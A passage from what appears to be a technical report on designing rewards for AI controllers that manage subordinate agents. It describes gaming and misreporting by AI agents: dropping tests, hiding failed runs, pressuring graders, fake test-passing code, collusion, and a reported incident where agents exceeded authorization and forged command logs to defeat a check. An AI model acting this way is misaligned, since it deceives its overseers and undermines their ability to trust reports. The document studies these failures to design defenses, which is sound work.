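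It can also help to get the estimates from someone with no stake in them. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* notes that if managers do not care how headquarters divides a resource, headquarters can simply ask them what they know, since they have no reason to lie. A controller rewarded for its team's score does have a stake in the division, so a separate model with no reward that depends on the answer could estimate each team's needs instead.

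The Groves and Loeb rule also lets controllers collude. Suppose A and B, which now receive three and five units, both report that additional units would be worth nothing to them. The split stays the same, so no computing power is wasted, but both charges fall to zero and no longer measure the value each controller loses because of the other's use.

Controllers might also pool their budgets. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes how agents began to coordinate in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. These agents urged others with little budget left to spend it for the group, although each agent was graded on its own task. Designers therefore cannot assume that separate budgets and grades will stop agents from pooling resources.

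### Cost terms in real controllers

The controllers that researchers have trained so far use simpler charges. Kimi K2.5's training limits waiting time rather than total computing power. *Kimi K2.5* divides a run into stages. In each stage, the main agent acts and may start a group of subordinates that work in parallel. The limit applies to

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

where S_main,t is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t and S_sub,i,t is the number that subordinate i takes. Only the slowest subordinate in each stage counts.

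This encourages the controller to divide work evenly. If the main agent takes one step and then gives three subordinates 30, 5 and 5 steps of work, the run has 31 critical steps. Dividing the same 40 steps into 14, 13 and 13 reduces the critical steps to 15, so the user waits about half as long.

But the measure does not penalize extra subordinates. If the main agent takes one step and starts three subordinates that take ten steps each, the run has 11 critical steps and 31 steps in all. Adding ten more ten-step subordinates raises the total to 131 but leaves the critical steps at 11. *Kimi K2.5* argues that creating too many subtasks brings little benefit under this measure. That is true of speed, but the extra subordinates may still improve the answer slightly, and the controller can then gain from them without penalty.

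For example, suppose several subordinates search for the same fact, each with an independent 60% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 93.6% with three subordinates and almost 100% with thirteen. If a correct answer earns 1, the ten extra subordinates raise the expected reward by 0.064 and use 100 more steps. A charge of 0.001 per step would deduct 0.01 for each subordinate. The fourth adds about 0.038 to the chance of success and the fifth about 0.015, but the sixth adds only about 0.006, so the controller would do best with five.

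Limiting critical steps makes sense if computing power is plentiful and speed is the main concern. If other teams need the same machines, the designer can keep the limit and add a charge for total steps.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-Orch*, do charge for the work that subordinates carry out. Their training method returns to a point in a run, tries several alternative decisions and records what each costs from there on. The cost reward for a decision is

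R_cost = (μ − C) / (σ + δ)

where C is its cost, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the alternatives' costs, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A decision that costs less than average earns a positive reward. Because all the alternatives start from the same point, the controller does not pay for expensive decisions made earlier in the run.

When Liu and colleagues removed this term, the subordinates' token costs rose by 24% on research questions, 73% on simulated household and shopping tasks, and 82% on mathematics. Despite the higher costs, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. The controller already had instructions to use the cheapest model capable of each step, but these were evidently not enough on their own to produce the same savings.

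With the term, the controller also learned to vary its choice of subordinate by task instead of simply choosing the cheapest. During training, the share of work going to the cheaper of two models rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on the household tasks, where the controller came to rely on the stronger model.

However, R_cost differs from a price per token. If two alternatives use 100 and 102 tokens, their rewards are about 1 and −1, and the rewards are the same if they use 100 and 1,900. The controller learns which alternative uses fewer tokens, but not whether the saving is large enough to justify a lower chance of success. The charge also doesn't depend on whether another team is waiting for the machines. Because Liu and colleagues measure cost by the tokens that subordinates produce, a controller could reserve an agent and leave it idle without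 being charged. To discourage this, a designer would have to charge for the time a resource is reserved, even if the controller doesn't use it.

### When the price is too high

A price that is too high can do more harm than no price. At 4.5 per unit, A would take one unit and B two. The other five would sit idle and the total would be 16, compared with 22.7 when units were free and A took six. At 2.5 per unit, only two units would sit idle and the total would be 26. If machines sit idle while valuable work is waiting, the price should probably come down.

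The right price also depends on how the reward measures success. In the earlier ticket example, the agents fix a hard ticket with probability 0.4 and the fix is worth 3, so an attempt is worth 1.2 on average. If the computing power it uses would produce 0.8 of value elsewhere, the controller should make the attempt. But if the controller earns 1 for every pass, whatever the ticket is worth, it will earn 0.4 on average and be charged 0.8. It will then decline the ticket, even though the price correctly reflects what other teams lose. The designer has to measure the reward and the charge in the same units of value.

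The rescaling that can magnify a small auxiliary reward can also magnify a small charge. When every attempt at a hard task fails, Liu and colleagues' method will reinforce whichever attempt used the fewest resources. Repeated often enough, this could teach a controller to give up early on hard tasks. The results for *E³-Orch* show no sign of such damage, since scores were higher with the charge in all three groups of tasks. A designer could avoid the risk by charging only for successful attempts, but the controller could then use any amount of resources on hopeless ones.

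A controller also has to receive the price as an input to respond to it. If the price is hidden from the controller and never changes during training, the controller may learn a fixed habit, such as starting five subordinates for every search. Giving the controller the price and varying it during training could help it learn when to economize.

Even a well-chosen charge can send computing power to the wrong team if the scores are wrong. Suppose B's tests are so weak that every unit appears to add 6, although its real gains are the same as before. Each of B's units now looks more valuable than A's best one, so the Groves and Loeb rule gives B all eight. B's measured result is 48, and it keeps 36.3 after being charged 11.7 for A's loss, but the real total is only 21.7. The rule doesn't prevent this because it rewards honest reports of the scores, and B reported its scores honestly.

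## Protecting the subordinates' scores from manipulation

Team B's tests were weak, but its controller reported the scores honestly. A controller can also inflate its subordinates' scores, and a reward based on those scores will reinforce whatever inflates them. It can set a low standard for finished work, leave bad runs out of its report, influence the grader or tolerate cheating by its subordinates. (Declining hard tasks and inventing trivial subtasks also raise scores, but by changing the work. These four routes make the same work look better.)

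### Low standards and missing runs

Suppose the designer has ten tests for a ticket, each for a different fault, and an agent's fix passes each test with probability 0.9. If "done" means passing all ten, the agent finishes about 35% of its tickets. If the controller can decide what "done" means and keeps only three of the tests, the agent finishes 73% with the same code. Each dropped test raises the score by a ninth, so training can lead the controller to drop them one at a time.

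Some tests should be removed because they are slow or fail at random, and a good controller would notice this. But the controller's score rises whether it removes a broken test or a useful one, so somebody else has to approve each removal.

A controller can also wait for the results and then remove the failures. If an agent fixes six tickets out of ten and the controller records three of the failures as "cancelled", the pass rate rises from 60% to 86%.

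Rerunning a task until it passes is harder to judge. If the tests are accurate and an agent fixes a hard ticket 40% of the time, five attempts produce at least one fix 92% of the time, and the designer gets that fix. But if no agent can fix the ticket and a wrong fix passes the tests 10% of the time, ten attempts still have a 65% chance of producing a pass, and the designer has paid for ten runs and has no working fix. A report that mentions only the passing run looks the same in both cases.

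Schools have removed bad results in a similar way. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) cites research that found American schools facing consequences for their pupils' test scores placed more children in special education and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period.

### Influence over the grader

Jacob and Levitt studied teachers and administrators who tampered with test results. In Chicago's public schools, staff handled the answer sheets of a yearly multiple-choice exam before sending them in. They were supposed to erase stray marks and darken faint ones, which made it easy to correct wrong answers too.

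Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating in the pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and then rose very little or fell the next, as would happen if the jump had not come from learning. The other was an improbable pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a weak class giving the same block of right answers to hard questions.

In ordinary classrooms, these signs were only weakly related. Among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, jumps in scores were far more common than that weak relationship predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they found in about 4 to 5% of classrooms a year (3.4% to 5.6%, depending on the cutoff they used). The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed most of the milder cases. When they tested it by changing three answers in a row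 for a quarter of the students in a class, it caught only 4% of these classes.

Fairly modest incentives also increased the cheating. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils with low scores. On the strictest definition, 1.1% of classrooms cheated on any given test. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. Yet the city dissolved no elementary schools on probation during those years, and holding pupils back had no direct effect on teachers' pay.

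Teachers were about 50% more likely to cheat when they gave the exam to their own pupils. Only third-grade teachers could give it to their own pupils, so other differences between the grades may explain part of the gap.

These teachers resemble the controller more than any other people or systems in this evidence do. They directed their pupils' work, and the city judged their school by the pupils' scores. The rate of 4 to 5% doesn't apply to an AI controller, because it has no job to lose. But the controller has the same opportunity to manipulate scores if it can edit them before they reach the designer.

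A controller with power over the grader may not need to edit anything. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such power in a simulated company staffed by language models. A reviewer had to report the cause of an outage. Another agent blamed an outside vendor, although company records showed that an internal change was responsible. In their public reports, 1.7% of reviewers blamed the vendor when the claim came from an intern, compared with 20% when it came from a vice president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings.

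The main reason was that reviewers investigated less. Across the whole experiment, 37 of the 42 reviewers who opened none of the relevant records blamed the vendor, compared with two of the 438 who opened at least one. In a smaller experiment of 48 runs, Ma and colleagues varied the title and the power separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, though a difference that large could be chance in so small a sample, and the title alone did not raise it. A controller that provides the grader's assignments and budget has a similar kind of power, even if it never mentions the grade it wants.

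Agents may also study a grader to fool it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) discusses the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which agents were supposed to obtain secret strings by exploiting particular security flaws. Many had already obtained the strings by unauthorized means but kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on whether they had used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to defeat this check, and some worked out how to make a record of their commands show actions they had not taken. OpenAI's grader made no such check. These agents wanted credit for their own tasks, but a controller that reports on a whole team would have more records to alter.

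### Cheating that the controller only tolerates

Suppose two coding agents can each fix 40% of the hard tickets. When the first agent can't fix a ticket, it reports the failure. The second instead writes code that returns the outputs the tests expect, so all of its tickets pass. Training will teach the controller to send hard tickets to the second agent, because this raises the pass rate from 40% to 100%, although the number of real fixes stays the same. The controller can learn this without telling the second agent to cheat or detecting that it does.

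This is easy to miss because the controller breaks no rule. Its logs show only that it gives work to the agent with the best record, as a good controller would, whereas a deleted test, a missing run or a message to the grader would leave a trace in its own actions. The reward also discourages the controller from looking more closely, because reading the second agent's code and rejecting the fakes uses computing power and brings the pass rate back down to 40%.

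A controller can also make cheating more likely through the way it delegates. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in people, who reported the results of die rolls and could earn more by reporting higher numbers. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes four groups. One group reported for themselves, and the other three had a machine report for them. Of those three, one wrote a rule for each possible roll, one chose examples to train the machine on, and one turned a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

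According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and about half of those who chose training examples. Among those who only set a goal, more than 84% were dishonest.

Like an AI controller, these participants gained from what a subordinate reported, but they were people. A vague goal may have tempted them because it let them benefit from a lie without having to ask for it explicitly. We have no reason to assume an AI controller needs such an excuse. But an instruction like "get the pass rate up" still leaves subordinates free to cheat without putting a forbidden instruction in the log, and training may favor such instructions simply because they raise scores.

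Subordinates may comply with even worse instructions. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now about two years old or older, so current rates may differ.

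Newer models also cheat when others appear to have got away with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

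Most of Vaid's 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but every other OpenAI model in the study also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. A designer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing subordinates carefully, as long as the controller cannot replace them with agents that score higher.

Vaid's agents were peers with no controller, but in many teams a controller would write the shared record and decide what to accept. One sentence from it could be enough to set off cheating. When Vaid told 68 agents, each working alone, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of them cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A controller could easily write such a sentence without thinking about cheating.

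### When every step is within the rules

Subordinates can also break a rule together even when no single action exceeds any agent's authority. Ma and colleagues tested this with a simulated customer service department. One customer asked five agents with different roles for compensation, one after another, without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent could approve up to $20 by itself. Company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but nothing enforced the cap, and an agent had to search the employee handbook to find it.

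The agents' targets gave them an incentive to pay compensation. Paying more than a threshold of $10 to $15 raised the customer's satisfaction score by two points, and paying nothing lowered it by one. Checking the payment history took six simulated minutes, while the target for handling the whole request was usually six to ten minutes.

Ma and colleagues ran the test 60 times with ten language models. The total exceeded the cap in 48 runs, and in 47 of these, several agents made payments that were each permitted but together exceeded the cap. These violations were common even under mild performance pressure (21 of 30 runs) and somewhat more common under strong pressure (26 of 30), when agents also received warnings from a manager and saw the consequences of missing their targets.

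Not knowing about the earlier payments explains only some of this. In 69% of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it could see the total so far. In one run, the billing agent read that earlier payments had reached exactly $40 and paid another $10, and the next agent read the new total and paid $15. However, few agents had looked up the policy, and only one of the 48 that crossed the cap explicitly acknowledged it.

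No controller directed these agents or was rewarded for their combined scores. If one had been rewarded for the average satisfaction score, the excess payments would have raised its reward even though it neither made nor approved them. The AI experiments by Vaid and by Ma and colleagues therefore show that subordinates can produce the violations, but not how a controller rewarded on their scores would respond. Of the studies described here, only those of the Chicago teachers and the die-roll participants included someone who gained from a subordinate's measured results, and in both studies that was a human.

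### Standards, records and graders outside the controller's authority

The controller needs authority to set low standards, leave out runs or pressure graders, and the designer can withhold that authority. The designer, or a separate system, can write the tests for a ticket before the controller sees it. The controller can still propose dropping a bad test, but the change should apply only to later tickets and only after someone else approves it. When the controller creates its own subtasks, nobody else has a standard for them, which is another reason to score only the whole ticket.

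The system that executes the agents can log each run when it starts and treat a cancelled run as a failure, so the controller gains nothing by cancelling runs that are going badly. But failed experiments also lower the controller's reward, so it may stop trying unfamiliar agents or methods. A designer could allow it a few trial runs that don't affect its reward, as long as it declares each one in advance.

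A grader should not depend on the controller for its work or budget, and it should judge the work instead of the controller's description of it. Ma and colleagues made a change of this kind to the outage reports. Before a report became official, a separate checker compared its conclusion with the evidence, without seeing the vice president's claim. None of the 20 new reports blamed the vendor, and all were complete.

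That result is weak evidence of how much the check helped, because all 20 runs used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a closely related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had never blamed the vendor on the vice president's word even without the check. An independent grader can also be inaccurate. Park's monitor overrated failed code even though no controller could influence it.

### Checks that the controller has not seen

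A designer can test whether scores are real by measuring some of the same work again in a way the controller could not prepare for. In 2002, Chicago's schools retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions a few weeks after the ordinary exam. The table shows how much the pupils' reading scores had risen since the previous year on the ordinary exam and on the retest. The figures for randomly chosen classrooms combine reading and mathematics.

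| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the most suspicious classrooms lost more than half of their gains, while the classrooms with apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. In a separate report on these results, Jacob and Levitt conclude that their method could distinguish gains due to cheating from gains due to outstanding teaching.

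For coding agents, the equivalent is a set of hidden tests. If a controller's team passes 90% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, while other teams' pass rates drop by only five points, the designer has a reason to read the team's code. A large gap can also arise because the controller set a low standard or because its subordinates fitted their code to the visible tests without intending to deceive. Whatever the cause, the designer learns that the score is too high.

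Hidden tests lose their value if they become part of the reward and the controller sees enough results to learn what they measure. The designer can replace them regularly and keep at least one check that never affects the reward. Hidden tests can also share the blind spots of the visible tests, particularly if the same person or model wrote both.

A cheat can still spread after a check exposes it, because even a cheat labeled as rejected shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

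Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the system accepts a cheat. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did when it was marked as accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, which Vaid suggests as a question for future research. Either way, the controller should not be able to mark work as accepted based on scores that determine its own reward.

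### Limits on the group's total

Individual limits failed in the compensation test because nobody had to add up the payments. Ma and colleagues changed the payment tool to check each payment against the customer's total for the quarter. In 20 new runs, the total never exceeded $40. These runs used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in two of six earlier runs, so the improvement is smaller than the overall figure of 48 in 60 suggests. But the tool blocks any payment that would take the total above the limit, so its effect depends much less on which model is used.

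The check did not stop agents from bypassing other decisions. In some runs, the finance agent rejected a request for compensation, and an agent in another role then paid it under its own authority. The total stayed within the cap, but the rejection had no effect. To prevent this, a rejection would have to apply to the request itself, no matter which agent made it next.

Group limits matter even more when the controller can create subordinates. If each subordinate may spend $20 and the controller can start ten of them, it has $200 to spend unless a limit also applies to the whole team. The same is true of attempts at a ticket, calls to a paid service or messages to a grader. But a group limit only works for things the designer can count, so it wouldn't help anyone discover that the second coding agent's fixes are fake.

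### Penalties for subordinates' violations

The designer can make tolerated cheating unprofitable by penalizing the controller when an audit finds a violation by one of its subordinates. Let g be what the controller gains from the cheat, p the probability that the audit catches it and F the penalty. If the controller also forfeits the gain when the audit catches the cheat, its expected reward from cheating is

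(1 − p)g − pF

Cheating has a negative expected payoff when the penalty F is greater than g(1 − p)/p, where g is the gain from cheating and p is the probability that the audit catches it. If cheating gains 2 and the audit catches 5% of cases, the penalty must exceed 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38. If the controller only forfeited the gain when caught, cheating would still gain it 1.9 on average. If the audit caught 20% of cases, a penalty above 8 would be enough, and at 1% it would have to exceed 198.

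An audit may miss many of the violations in the cases it examines, as Jacob and Levitt found when they altered answer sheets themselves. A designer can similarly estimate p, the probability that an audit catches a violation, by planting known violations and counting how many the auditors find.

The penalty should apply to each violation. If the controller's penalty is no larger when ten cheats are found than when one is, then after the first cheat it has little reason to prevent the other nine. Gans and Holden describe a similar problem in the OpenAI incident, where agents that believed OpenAI had already disqualified them had nothing more to lose.

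The designer of a controller can set a penalty of any size, unlike a company, which can't fine employees without limit because they have limited wealth and can quit. Whether the size of the penalty changes the controller's behavior depends on how the training uses it. The Conductor's training method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose four of the eight attempts in a group contain a cheat worth 2 and the other four earn 0. An audit examines the whole group 5% of the time and always finds the cheats.

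Cheating attempts end up one standard deviation above the average in groups without an audit and one below it in groups with an audit, whether the penalty is 38 or 38,000. Training therefore pushes the controller toward cheating 19 times for each time it pushes it away, with equal strength each time. To discourage cheating, the designer would have to audit more than half of the groups or stop dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, rare large penalties make training less stable, so more frequent audits with smaller penalties may still be the better choice.

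No penalty will deter the controller if it can destroy the evidence and still keep much of its gain. If erasing the log uses up 0.5 of the gain, the controller keeps the other 1.5 and is never penalized. Gans and Holden also show that stronger audits can lead the agents that still break the rules to hide their violations better. The controller therefore shouldn't have permission to change the logs that auditors use, or be able to find out in advance which tasks the auditors will examine.

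Rewarding honest reports of failure also helps. On a ticket that nobody can fix, an honest failure earns 0, so if a detected fake only loses the credit for a fix, even a small chance of escaping detection makes faking worthwhile. If the designer gives 1 point for correctly reporting that a ticket is impossible, the penalty needed to deter faking falls from 38 to 18, because cheating now has to beat 1 instead of 0. But if the controller gets this point for every failure, it has less reason to try. Where a real fix earns 2 and succeeds 40% of the time, an attempt adds 0.8 to the expected reward without the point for failure and only 0.4 with it. A moderate deduction for using computing power could then lead the controller to give up.

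Penalties can also teach a controller to conceal what its subordinates did. If it loses 40 for any violation that becomes known, it has a reason never to report one. The designer can avoid this by taking back the gain from any violation the controller reports, and applying the penalty only when an audit finds the violation first. The controller should not earn a bonus for each report, because it could then gain by encouraging violations and reporting them.

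### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

Auditors also need a reason to report what they find. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole analyzed a three-level hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how easy the agent's job was. It can hide this proof but not forge it. If the principal believes an easy job was hard, the agent can earn the same pay with less effort, so it is willing to share this benefit with a supervisor that hides the proof.

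If the supervisor's silence is worth 2 to the agent, the agent can offer up to 2 for it, so the principal has to pay the supervisor at least 2 for the proof. The principal can also reduce what the agent gains from concealment, but this usually weakens the agent's incentives to work.

Tirole's agent has to make a deal with the supervisor, but a controller and its subordinates don't, because the designer has already linked the controller's reward to their scores. If the reward is the average score of three agents, a cheat that adds 0.3 to one agent's score adds 0.1 to the controller's reward. To get the controller to report the cheat, the designer has to make reporting worth more than the 0.1 it would lose. It is simpler to give the job of reporting cheats to an auditor whose reward does not depend on the scores.

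A separate auditor could still collude with the controller if each can do something for the other. Ma and colleagues define, but did not test, a risk they call "reciprocal approval collusion", in which two agents repeatedly check each other's requests less carefully than similar requests from others, although nobody told them to collude. To distinguish collusion from general carelessness, a designer has to compare how the auditor treats several controllers.

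Some language models agree to schemes that inflate both parties' results. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had models run six firms that competed and traded in a simulated coffee business. When two rival roasters each had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. These firms were rivals rather than supervisor and subordinate, but the result suggests that a designer should test how a potential auditor responds to such offers before relying on it. Assigning auditors to tasks at random and keeping them from communicating with the controller may also help.

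Rewarding auditors for the violations they report also gives them a reason to fabricate evidence. Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot do this, but an AI auditor with permission to edit files could plant a violation and collect the reward. The designer can give the auditor read-only access and reward it only for violations that a separate test confirms.

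## Setting rewards when the subordinates also learn

Most of the controllers described so far direct frozen subordinates. If the subordinates keep learning while they work, the controller can also raise its reward by changing them.

Suppose a coding agent fixes 40% of its hard tickets and reports the rest as failures. It learns from its own reward, which it gets for each ticket the controller accepts. If the controller accepts code that just returns the outputs the tests expect, the agent will gradually learn to write such code, and its pass rate will climb toward 100%. If the agents were frozen, the controller could get such code only by picking an agent that already cheated. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the agent's parameters become a new node, with an arrow from the controller's plan and another to next month's scores.

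The same arrows also allow changes that the designer wants. A controller that gives an agent practice on database tickets may end up with a good database agent, and a rule that stops the controller from changing its subordinates would also prevent this improvement. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the subordinates | The controller changing their parameters during its training | The subordinates don't improve |
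| Training everyone on one shared reward | Conflict between the controller's reward and the subordinates' | Bad work on a winning team earns credit, and everyone learns from the same faulty score |
| Rewarding subordinates for obeying | A superior's mistakes spoiling what its subordinates learn | Subordinates earn nothing for correcting a bad order |
| Letting the controller pay for results | Subordinates' own rewards pulling them away from the common result | The controller buys whatever its own reward values |

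### Freezing the subordinates

*Kimi K2.5* argues for freezing the subordinate agents because credit is hard to assign and because training them alongside the controller is unstable. When both learn, each side's experience goes out of date as the other changes. For example, a controller may learn to write long instructions because its agents ignore short ones, and the agents may then learn to follow short ones.

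The Kimi team used fixed, saved versions of the model as subordinates and treated their outputs as observations, much like search results, when training the controller. To save computation, the team started with small subordinates and later switched to larger ones. Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the system to a football team in which only the coach trains.

Freezing the subordinates limits the team's performance to what their existing abilities allow. Zhang makes this point about the Puppeteer, which directs frozen agents.

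Freezing the subordinates' parameters also doesn't fully prevent the controller from influencing how they behave later. A designer will eventually replace the subordinates and may train the new ones on records of work that the controller directed, so the controller's choices can shape its future subordinates. The controller can also change how a frozen agent behaves by leaving notes for it in a shared file.

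### Training everyone on one reward

*General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SELFCEST, a system in which a small language model acts as the controller and gives subtasks to copies of itself. The copies work separately and send back short results. The controller and the copies share one set of parameters, so every training step changes all of them. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus penalties if the controller or the longest-running copy writes too much.

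One reward can train the whole team because of how probabilities multiply. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of everything the controller and the copies wrote, so its logarithm is a sum with one part for each of them. A training algorithm can multiply each part by the same reward R, and the total update is right on average:

R · ∇log p(run) = Σᵢ R · ∇log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of what member i wrote, and ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm fastest. An update that is right on average can still be very noisy, because a member that returned nonsense gets full credit whenever the others made up for it.

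Li and colleagues considered difference rewards, but these would have meant rerunning everything that happened after each copy started. They instead used a crude gate that ignores any copy that doesn't return a readable final answer. Of eight training runs without the gate, five ended with a model worse than the untrained one, and the other three had sudden drops in reward, which supports the Kimi team's worry about instability. A seemingly fairer gate, which gave credit only to copies whose results the controller used, had a best accuracy of 0.40, compared with 0.86 for the crude one. It identified these copies by matching text, and the controller sometimes wrote the same text by coincidence.

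With the crude gate, SELFCEST matched or beat the untrained model on every test and used fewer tokens.

| Test | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, SELFCEST | Tokens, untrained | Tokens, SELFCEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.83 | 2,028 | 1,705 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3,928 | 1,850 |
| MATH-Hard | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1,124 | 932 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions over long texts) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1,214 | 644 |
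| MuSiQue (questions over long texts) | 0.35 | 0.51 | 2,417 | 810 |

These comparisons don't show how much the copies' learning contributed, because none of them includes a controller trained over frozen copies. A variant of the same model built for long reasoning scored higher than SELFCEST on MATH-Hard, at 0.66, but used about five times as many tokens.

Under a shared reward, the controller gains nothing from a copy that looks good on its subtask but spoils the answer. But the result then depends on how the designer checks the answer. If the tests for a ticket accept fake fixes, training will make the controller better at requesting them and the copies better at writing them. A designer also shouldn't use another copy as the auditor, since its behavior would shift along with the rest of the team's.

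Much of the research on teams of language models involves training the workers. In Zhang's collection, 23 works reward individual agents, almost three times as many as reward the controller. Recent examples of the 23 include a method for training one model in two roles and a study of why training several agents together is unstable.

### Rewarding subordinates for obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton gave each level of a hierarchy its own reward. Their system had to find a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. One manager was responsible for the whole maze, four managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down to single squares. Each manager told the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search the current area.

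Under a rule called "reward hiding", a manager rewards a subordinate for carrying out its order, even if the order was a mistake. If the subordinate disobeys and happens to reach the manager's own goal, it gets no reward. A second rule, "information hiding", keeps each level from seeing more than it needs. Subordinates don't know what their manager has been told to do, and the manager's superior doesn't see how the manager carries out its own orders.

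Reward hiding lets subordinates learn before their managers have. A low-level manager can become good at moving east while the top level is still sending its subordinates to the wrong corner. Dayan and Hinton's feudal system started more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but it later learned much faster. The same happened after they moved the goal. They did little to tune either system, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also admit that the method can be very inefficient, since subordinates must learn to carry out every order their manager gives, including useless ones.

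In the maze, a bad order is a temporary problem. The manager doesn't reach its goal, so it gets less reward and learns to give different orders. A faulty goal is much worse, because the manager gets more reward for giving bad orders and nothing corrects this.

Suppose a controller is rewarded for passed tests and orders two agents to make a failing test pass. One agent finds that the test is wrong and reports this. The other writes code that just returns the expected output. Under reward hiding, the honest agent earns 0 and the other earns 1, so training spreads the controller's flawed goal to every level below it. Information hiding makes this harder to notice, since the designer at the top sees only that the test passed. If both agents had instead shared a reward for whether the program works, the honest report could have earned a reward.

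A designer who uses layered rewards can keep part of each subordinate's reward outside its superior's control. For example, the designer could reward an agent for correctly reporting a bad test, regardless of its orders, and let it send the report without going through the controller.

Researchers have since rebuilt the feudal idea with neural networks, in which an upper level sets goals less often than the lower level acts.

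### Subtracting the payments

A controller can also leave subordinates with their own rewards and add payments for doing what it wants. Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024), in *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, trained a manager that does this. Its objective is

J = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ (rᵢ,ₜ − pᵢ,ₜ)

where rᵢ,ₜ is what agent i earns from its own work at time t, pᵢ,ₜ is what the manager pays it, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Each agent learns from r + p.

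The subtraction is easy to overlook when the payments are only numbers in a computer. Suppose the agents' own rewards total 10 and the manager can pay out 2 more. The table shows the manager's score under three rules.

| Manager's score | No payment | Pays 2, and the agents' own rewards rise by 1 | Pays 2, and nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own rewards minus payments | 10 | 9 | 8 |
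| Agents' own rewards only | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Everything the agents receive | 10 | 13 | 12 |

Under the middle rule, giving out points doesn't lower the manager's score, so it will give any number of them for the smallest improvement. Under the last rule, the manager can raise its score by giving out points even when nothing improves. A designer could make this second mistake by letting a controller set its agents' rewards and then scoring the controller on their average reward.

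Akatsuka and colleagues tested their manager in a simulated supply chain. Three factories bought parts from either a cheap supplier with little capacity or an expensive one with plenty. Each factory preferred the cheap supplier, but when all three used it, deliveries were late and they all lost reward. With the manager's payments, the factories bought more from the expensive supplier. Their average reward, not counting these payments, rose from 0.505 to 0.617. The manager's score was 0.610, so it paid out about 1% of what the factories earned.

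The factories were simple learners that responded to the manager's payments without trying to influence them. Akatsuka and colleagues warn that cleverer agents might exploit the manager. For instance, a factory could refuse to use the expensive supplier until the manager offered more.

### Learning contracts

The manager in the supply chain could see what each factory ordered, but the principal in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) sees only the outcomes of an agent's actions. At each step, the principal offers a contract that lists a payment for every possible outcome. The payments can't be negative, so the principal can't fine the agent. The principal earns the value of the outcome minus the payment.

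In their running example, the agent has two actions. One costs the agent 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time. The other is free and produces it 10% of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. Without a contract, the agent takes the free action and the principal expects about 0.16. If nothing comes after this decision, a payment of b for a good outcome makes the costly action worthwhile when

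0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b

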